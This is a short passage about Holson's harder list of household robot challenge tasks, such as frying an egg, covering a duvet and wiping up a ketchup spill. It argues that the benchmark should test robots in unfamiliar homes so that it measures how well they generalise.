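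Holson has also published a harder list of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Robots must fry an egg and slide it onto a plate without breaking it, take the rubbish out to the kerb, and put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. Some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge about without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Holson describes current robots as having the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer.

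Neither list requires the robot to work somewhere new. A company could win every medal by recording demonstrations in one house, with one pan and one duvet, and its robot might still fail in the house next door. Forecasters would learn more about household robots if the first 15 tasks were repeated in ten strangers' homes and Sunday's "adaptation cost" were reported alongside the score.
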